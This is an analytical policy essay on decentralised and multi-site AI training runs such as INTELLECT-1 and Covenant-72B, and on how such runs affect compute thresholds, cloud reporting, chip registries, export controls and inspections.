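*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a training run that the start-up Prime Intellect organised on up to 112 H100s at a time, spread over five countries. The machines exchanged updates about every 38 minutes. The chips spent 83 percent of the time training when the machines were on different continents and 96 percent when all were in the United States. The chips ran at 36 to 41 percent of peak speed, which would be normal in a single cluster.

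In practice, connections sometimes slowed down for no apparent reason, so the software kept measuring them and rearranging the order in which machines passed on their updates. When a new machine joined, the others usually paused while it downloaded the model, which took 30 to 60 minutes.

Prime Intellect chose who could take part in INTELLECT-1, but anyone with the right hardware could join the Covenant-72B run and earn rewards through a blockchain. Participants could submit useless or copied work, so a program tested a sample of the updates on small amounts of data. The program gave an update a negative score if it improved the model more on random data than on the participant's assigned data. The system used updates from at most 20 participants per round, and 16.9 on average.

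Lidin and colleagues' figures for batch size and timing imply that the whole Covenant-72B training run took about 80 days. Colossus 2 could do the same amount of arithmetic in about nine minutes at 30 percent utilisation with 8-bit numbers. The model is above the European Commission's guideline of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models, but it would have needed 21 times as much compute to reach the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk.

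Covenant-72B performs respectably for its size. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained with about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. INTELLECT-1 had scored 32.7 percent and an early version of Consilience 24.2 percent, about what random guessing would give. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and later developers have had better training data. After fine-tuning, Covenant-72B also did much worse on school mathematics than K2, a conventionally trained model of similar size (63.9 against 79.0 percent). Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons don't isolate the effect of training over the internet.

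At least one earlier project worked with a bigger model than Covenant-72B. In 2025, the company 0G Labs reported adapting DiLoCo to train a 107-billion-parameter model on separate clusters. The parameter count alone doesn't show whether training it took more compute than training Covenant-72B.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pre-training because much of the time is spent generating answers, which machines can do without exchanging updates, even if their copy of the model is a few steps out of date. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes refining a 32-billion-parameter model this way on a network that anyone could join. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines took part, and those generating answers did four times as much computing as those updating the model. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which the refined model seemed to perform worse than the original,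 though they say the cause may have been unrelated to decentralisation.

### Forecasts for internet training

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading developers' runs. If both rates continued, decentralised projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks the techniques could probably work at that scale but doubts that the projects can gather enough chips this decade.

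It based this on two earlier networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins on their own computers, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A network running at that speed for 100 days would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU's threshold, but this assumes full utilisation. At a normal utilisation of 30 to 50 percent, the total would be between 6 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, so even the largest volunteer computing project to date would reach the threshold only at the top of that range.

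The other comparison is Bitcoin, whose participants own roughly $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy about a gigawatt of AI computing, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin's specialised machines can't train language models, so the comparison only shows how much people might invest in a decentralised network if it paid them well enough. Based on both examples, Epoch AI thinks decentralised training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold.

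Decentralized training networks may be further behind leading data centers than Epoch AI estimated. It put the effective speed of the network that trained Covenant-72B at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about a 300th of a leading data center's. But the training run used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP over 80 days, an average of about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which would make the gap more than 4,000-fold. Epoch AI's figure may be closer to the chips' peak speed.

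Growth also seems to have slowed. Covenant-72B used about eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1, which was reported 15 months earlier. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, no faster than the leading developers' rate. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but they don't suggest that decentralised projects are catching up.

Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP is much easier than catching up with the leading developers. A decentralised run would reach it around spring 2027 with twentyfold growth, or in early 2028 with fivefold growth. At the pace of the Covenant-72B run, about 360 participants with eight B200s each, or roughly 2,850 chips in total, could do this in 80 days, before allowing for any loss from the extra copies. A modest data center could hold that many chips.

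### Companies linking their own data centers

Google has trained Gemini models across several data centers since the first version, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* and Google's own publications, which Kryś and colleagues cite for Gemini 1.5. The public doesn't know how far apart the data centers were. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* refers to "multiple data center campuses", while Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes the Gemini 2.5 run as split among nearby buildings. The distance matters when reading public data, because buildings less than 10 kilometres apart can appear as one data center in Epoch AI's database.

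Kryś and colleagues also list GPT-4.5 as a model that OpenAI trained at several data centers. Epoch AI based its estimate of the model's training hardware on a single Microsoft cluster in Arizona. If OpenAI also used chips elsewhere, the estimate could be too low.

Microsoft has described a long-distance network for its cloud business, Azure, that would support "large-scale distributed training across multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions". Epoch AI connects this plan with the Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft had signed more than $10 billion of contracts with fibre companies to connect its data centers. The plan and contracts show that Microsoft is serious about training across sites, but not which models it has trained this way. Nvidia has been more specific, reporting that in a May 2025 test it trained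 a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 kilometres apart.

Even a well-funded company can have trouble linking sites, as SpaceX reportedly did with Colossus 1 because of link delays and mismatched chips. Decoupled DiLoCo is meant to tolerate both problems.

### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

In October 2025, Epoch AI studied whether a company could split one training run among many sites without using a low-communication method. Its hypothetical design placed 23 data centers beside gas power plants in the eastern United States and connected them with a 4,800-kilometre fibre network. Each plant had 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. The sites would have 10 gigawatts of power and about 3.7 million Nvidia chips in total, enough for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, a hundred times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

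The sites would exchange updates after every step, so Epoch AI had to work out how long a step would last and how fast the network could be:

- **Time per step.** The run would use 2,000 trillion tokens, with 1.1 billion in each step. That makes about 1.8 million steps, or just under five seconds each over 100 days.
- **Time allowed for the exchange.** To lengthen the run by no more than 5 percent, each exchange would have to take less than 250 milliseconds.
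- **Signal delay.** Light in fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, which adds up to 24 milliseconds over the whole network.
- **Sending the data.** The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, sending one set of changes at 6 petabits per second takes about 190 milliseconds.

The total is about 220 milliseconds, just within the limit. A connection of 6 petabits per second has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million (including $290 million for laying the fibre), less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. Participants in an internet project have to compress their updates because, unlike a large company, they can't buy connections like these.

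The weakest assumption is probably the number of tokens per step, which Epoch AI extrapolated from much smaller models. DeepSeek's V3 used at most 63 million tokens per step. If the imagined model learned well only with fewer tokens per step, the sites would have to exchange updates more often and would need either more bandwidth or a method like DiLoCo. Permits for fibre across many states could also take longer than the engineering. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses and to split a run only when they can't get enough power in one place.

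### Whether companies need to split training soon

Figures Epoch AI published in November 2025 suggested that developers wouldn't need to split a training run across sites within the next two years. If trends held, the largest training run in late 2027 would use about 2.5 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to hold about 5 million each when complete. It expected Fairwater to be fully operational by September 2027.

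That margin has since narrowed. Epoch AI now expects Fairwater to be completed in 2028, and Colossus 2, with about 1.5 million H100e, may remain the largest site until the second half of 2027. A developer that wanted 2.5 million H100e for one training run in late 2027 might therefore have to combine sites.

It isn't clear that any developer will want so many chips. No public estimate puts a training run close to the amount of compute Colossus 2 alone could supply in 90 days. Developers could also train for longer instead of using more chips.

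Companies may link sites even when their biggest campus has enough power, in order to use chips that would otherwise be idle. In one experiment with Decoupled DiLoCo, Google's researchers started with four groups of chips and added up to twelve more whenever simulated spare capacity became available. The run took 62 percent of the original time, compared with 80 percent for conventional training, and benchmark scores were about the same. The model had only 2 billion parameters, but a company with spare chips at many sites would have good reason to try this on a larger one.

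## Whether distributed training defeats rules that rely on large clusters

A developer can't avoid the EU's or California's threshold by splitting a training run among several sites, because both count all the operations used to train a model, wherever the chips were. If four data centers each did a quarter of a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer would have to produce the same documents as if one data center had done the whole run. But the regulator would be less likely to notice, since no single site, power permit or cloud bill would show the full size of the run.

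A rule based on cluster size may not apply at all when training is spread across several sites. Executive Order 14110 would not have required a report on four sites each just below the threshold for computing speed, even if they were all training the same model. The Commerce Department's proposed rule could have covered linked sites, but only if their connections were hundreds of times faster than those used to train models over the internet.

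No cluster rule of this kind appears to be in force, so for now distributed training mainly affects how well governments can enforce their existing model thresholds. It will also matter if they try to write cluster rules again.

### Compute structuring

In compute structuring, a developer divides an AI training run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees enough of it to report. This resembles structuring in banking, where customers break a large payment into small ones to avoid the reports that banks must file on large ones. Kryś and colleagues conclude that low-communication methods such as DiLoCo have made compute structuring much more feasible, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

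A cloud company could look for structuring by checking how much data a customer's chips exchange with outside addresses. It would see only its own part of the run, so several companies would have to compare their findings. Kryś and colleagues thought in 2025 that work on customer identity checks and monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with this.

They also worry about shutting down a dangerous model, mainly in decentralised training. A government can order a data center's operator to stop a run. In a fully peer-to-peer network, participants would coordinate directly, newcomers could join without approval, and the others would carry on if one dropped out, so no one could carry out an order to stop the run. Use of a finished model could become just as hard to stop. Today, anyone who downloads an open model still needs a lot of specialised hardware to run it on a large scale, usually in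 a data center, where a government can intervene.

No training network had reached that point by mid-2025, though some projects were aiming for it. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo still relies on a central program, and turning it off would presumably halt the run.

Pooled chips could also let more groups train capable models, especially if companies that now release models openly stop doing so. Kryś and colleagues don't take a position on whether this would be bad overall. They point out that people could contribute private data to a model without handing it over, and that collectively owned models could reduce dependence on a few companies. Start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, and Prime Intellect hoped to reach the level of OpenAI's o3 by the end of that year. Covenant-72B, the largest decentralised pre-training run with published figures since then, was far below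 that level.

In autumn 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball made a broader case against compute thresholds in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. He argued that a fixed threshold covers more and more small developers as chips get cheaper, while a rising one misses small models that have become as capable as older large ones. American proposals would have required cloud companies to check a customer's identity only if the customer rented enough compute to train a very large model. Ball also thought anyone who wanted to avoid the check would know from the limit how to split up their training. He was worried about less visible actors doing this, not OpenAI or its main rivals.

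Ball cautioned that this might never work. He didn't know whether a run could span data centers with different owners, how far apart they could be or whether they could use different chips. Between them, INTELLECT-1 and Google's tests of Decoupled DiLoCo have since shown that small runs can span different owners, long distances and different chips.

His argument is strongest against identity checks that each cloud company applies separately. It is weaker against thresholds for models, because splitting a training run doesn't change its total compute, and a developer that sells the model has to be able to account for that total.

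### How the replies have held up

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told the publication Transformer in 2025 that fears about distributed training were overstated. Several arguments support their view, but some have held up better than others.

Splitting a training run across sites wastes computation, and Transformer inferred from the companies' preference for giant campuses that the loss was substantial. The loss now looks small for a few well-connected sites, judging by Google's tests of Decoupled DiLoCo and Epoch AI's design for a 23-site run. With thousands of participants, a run could need several times as much computation. That would seriously handicap anyone competing with the leading developers, but it is much less of an obstacle to reaching the EU's threshold, which a few megawatts of chips can reach in three months.

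Heim and Pilz also argued that only about a dozen companies own enough data centers to train a leading model, even if they combine several sites, and that a government could watch those companies' chip purchases. Each site would still be too big to hide, as would the construction work for the fibre between sites. This argument remains convincing for the largest developers, whose biggest sites are hard to miss, but less so for sites too small to appear in Epoch AI's database. The point about fibre has also weakened, since Google and the Covenant-72B project have both trained models over much slower connections than conventional training needs.

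*Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates that Europe had about 123,000 H100e in operation at the start of 2026, spread over clusters too small for leading models. If the clusters were linked and all the chips worked on one run for 90 days at 30 percent utilisation, using 8-bit numbers, they could perform about 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than the estimate for Grok 4. The European figure may be too low. The report presumably counts only part of the hardware, since its figure for the United States, about 1.4 million H100e, is a tenth of what Epoch AI's estimates imply.

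The report recommends that the EU prepare its power grid and fibre network for distributed training. Some governments may soon be paying for distributed training runs, so a regulator can't treat a run as suspicious just because it is distributed.

#### Export controls

Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to stay relevant because splitting a run doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. They are right, but the controls limit a developer only if governments keep the chips out of its country. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported in January that the Trump administration would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. According to Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026), records released by the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee show that the Commerce Department approved exports of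 879,868 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Some of these chips may never have arrived, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. If all the approved chips had been H200s, which match the H100 in peak speed, they would have had more than ten times the estimated capacity of Huawei's site in Horinger.

Other chips have allegedly reached China illegally. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer, helped supply restricted chips to China.

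American policy has tightened again since then. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff) describes a Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November and requires a licence for some shipments to overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to a company based in China. An operator may also need a licence to start serving such a company with chips it already has. This is the closest thing to a cluster rule now in force, and it could have the same problem as Order 14110 if Commerce doesn't add up what one customer rents at different sites.

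#### Reinforcement learning and larger extrapolations

Transformer qualified its reassurance by warning that reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pre-training. As reinforcement learning's share of training grows, more of the compute that regulators have to count could come from work that doesn't need a large site.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that distributed training could produce models above every existing or proposed compute threshold on hardware that monitoring rules don't cover, though its simulations extrapolate well beyond any run demonstrated so far. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI. MIRI therefore has to plan for evasion by determined governments, which would be harder to prevent than the evasion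 the EU might face from a commercial developer.

No real case of compute structuring appears to have come to light. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried it, because a successful attempt would stay hidden.

### What each remedy would record

Most proposed remedies would give officials information that satellite images can't. None would produce much public data unless a law also required publication.

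| Remedy | Records it would create | Cost in privacy or trade secrets | Adoption, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Owner and location of each AI chip | Shows each company's purchases, fleet and sites | None known |
| Cloud reporting and sharing | Customers' identities, and the size and timing of large jobs | Reveals customers' research plans | Proposed in the US, never completed |
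| Location verification | Where exported chips are | Lets a supplier or government follow a customer's hardware | US bill pending |
| Broader cluster definition | A list of smaller or linked clusters | Many more owners have to register | None known |
| Whistleblower protection | Reports from insiders | Officials may receive company secrets | Partial |
| Financial audits | Spending on chips, power and rented compute | Shows prices, suppliers and budgets | None known for training compute |
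| Inspections | Hardware seen at a site, and perhaps how it is used | Outsiders enter the site and may see its work | None known for training compute |

### Reporting by cloud companies

Cloud reporting is aimed most directly at structuring. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a method that relies mostly on records cloud companies already keep for billing and maintenance:

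1. A cloud company compares each job's total operations, speed and internal networking with set limits. It labels the job as training, possible training or neither. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶, the limit for this first check might be 10²⁴, because small jobs can add up.
2. It reports the large jobs to a central body, using a customer identifier instead of a name.
3. The central body adds up each customer's jobs if they follow one another, or if they run at the same time and exchange a lot of data.
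4. If the total is above the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough, inspectors take a closer look.

Suppose a customer ran 40 jobs of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, each with a different company. Each company would see a modest job, but the central body would see a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and ask the customer to explain.

Seferis and Fist aim to make evasion so slow that a training run would take three years or more, by which time the model would be out of date. They also assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host a leading training run. That is plausible, but far more companies could host part of a run that just passes 10²⁵ FLOP.

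Seferis and Fist support their method with a logical argument and have not tested it on real customers' records. They expect that even a thousandfold cut in the data exchanged between sites would leave a noticeable, regular pattern of traffic. The participants in Covenant-72B cut the data they exchanged about 4,400-fold. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if developers learned to train parts of a large model while exchanging almost no data.

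The first step is to recognise a training job. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites classifiers that, in cooperative conditions, identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who are trying to fool them, and the classifiers become less accurate when a run is spread over several providers.

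The method doesn't require cloud companies to read a customer's code or data. In one version that Ansari describes, they would only keep a running count of each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as it approached the threshold. But cloud companies such as Google and Microsoft also develop models, and the count could show them when a competitor was starting a large run. Sending the figures to a regulator would be safer than having the companies share them with one another.

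Cloud records also don't cover developers that train on their own chips, as Google and Meta do. These companies would have to report on themselves. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures or voluntary cooperation, and that none has an independent technical way to check reported compute.

### Chip registries and location checks

A registry would cover chips whether or not their owner rents them out. It could reveal a buyer quietly accumulating hardware or a batch of missing chips. If officials released totals, it would also improve public estimates of the world's stock of chips. But it would show only what someone could train with their chips, not whether they had trained it.

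A registry that began with new chips would miss the millions already sold, which are harder to register. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes that governments locate most existing chips when an agreement takes effect. They would probably find the big companies' chips quickly, but smuggled chips, which are the most important for a registry to include, would be the hardest to find.

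Location checks are closer to becoming law. The Chip Security Act would require a way to detect whether exported advanced chips have gone somewhere they shouldn't. The Commerce Department could choose between methods, including inspections, company statements and signals from the chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, but at that point it hadn't yet voted on this one.

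The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking is feasible. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, that the company could do it. The account is Foster's, and the representatives put nothing in writing. At the end of November, Nvidia said it would require smaller specialist cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can report where their chips are. This makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend, at least for customers who cooperate.

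The Chip Security Act would do little about training runs split among sites inside the United States, because it covers only chips sent abroad. Knowing a chip's correct location also doesn't show who is using it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the version a House committee passed in March gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the main requirement and described inspections only as "periodic". An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sensible, and the department could fix the problem by making visits random.

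### Broader definitions of a cluster

Lawmakers could also redefine a cluster so that separate sites working on the same job count as one. MIRI's proposed agreement already does this by requiring registration of any group of AI chips above a fairly low limit if the chips are in one place, have fast connections or work together on a task. Rahman points out that this would make split training illegal but not easy to detect, because the owner of a small site could deny any link to the others.

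MIRI has therefore added a limit on the chips' total memory, which restricts what unregistered sites can contribute to a run that uses DiLoCo or a similar method. MIRI says the change "closes the distributed training loophole". That seems too strong, because by MIRI's own account the change makes evasion more expensive and easier to detect, and some developers are already working on ways to split a model among participants that each have less memory.

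The main burden would fall on people who aren't trying to evade the rule. MIRI tried to set its limit high enough that ordinary individuals wouldn't break the rule by accident, but universities and small companies would still have to register. MIRI's limit is meant to enforce a halt to dangerous AI development, so a law with a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP could set a higher limit. Counting linked sites together would add little work for large companies, because they already know which of their data centers are used for the same training run.

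### Whistleblowers, audits and inspections

Technicians and engineers can tell officials what a training run is for, which sensors cannot detect. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an overview of its recent research, describes whistleblower protection as easy to introduce because it needs no new technology. Such protection should work best against large operations, since hiding many sites requires many people to keep quiet.

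California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report serious dangers from advanced models. The US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May 2026, but the House of Representatives still had to vote on it. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the bill would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected, keep their names confidential and forbid employers to retaliate. Officials would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill covers illegal exports, so an employee would get no reward for reporting that a company had understated its training compute.

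Rahman includes financial audits among the countermeasures. Auditors look for spending on chips, electricity or rented compute that a company's declared business doesn't explain. Audits could work well against a company that has to keep proper accounts, but less well against a government agency or a company with secret funding. Like a cloud bill, an audit can't separate training from other uses unless the company records them separately.

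Inspectors can confirm that chips exist and check whether a site is connected to others. MIRI's agreement would let the United States and China inspect sites at random or on suspicion. Inspectors could use electricity meter readings to help choose which sites to visit, but Ansari warns that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation. Ansari adds that no published study measures how often this method would raise false alarms.

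The owner's trade secrets are the biggest obstacle to closer inspection. Researchers are working on checks that would reveal less. MIRI's summary describes a device that would record a kind of fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a site. Inspectors could later ask the owner to resend some of the data and check whether the fingerprints matched, without reading the data.

The most direct remedy would be a meter on each chip that counts its operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but Ansari notes that they were designed to find faults and would be easy to tamper with. Ansari cites a study estimating that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chip makers started now, regulators could rely on them between 2032 and 2034.

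### Whether governments should try

Some critics reject the whole approach. Ansari cites Mueller, who considers it unrealistic to govern general-purpose computing. Ball argues that officials should assume they don't control AI development and prepare society for its effects. He fears that attempts at control would drive developers out of sight, much as prohibition did with the drug trade.

Training large AI models depends on specialised chips from a few manufacturers, and volunteers' home computers are a poor substitute. Governments therefore have far fewer hardware owners to monitor than they would if any computer were suitable.

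The objection becomes stronger as the hardware needed to reach a threshold gets cheaper. If a threshold stays at 10²⁵ FLOP while chips improve, more organisations will be able to reach it, and checking them all will require more intrusive rules. Ansari also expects chip manufacturing to become less concentrated, perhaps before secure meters are ready. Raising the threshold would keep the number of organisations manageable but leave some capable models below it.

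Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments may not need to intervene in decentralised training if its models stay well behind the leading ones and society has time to build defences. The first condition appears to hold for now, since Covenant-72B is far behind the leading models. But Covenant-72B is weaker evidence about what a company or government could do by secretly linking its own data centres, since it would have more money, better network connections and no reason to publish its results.
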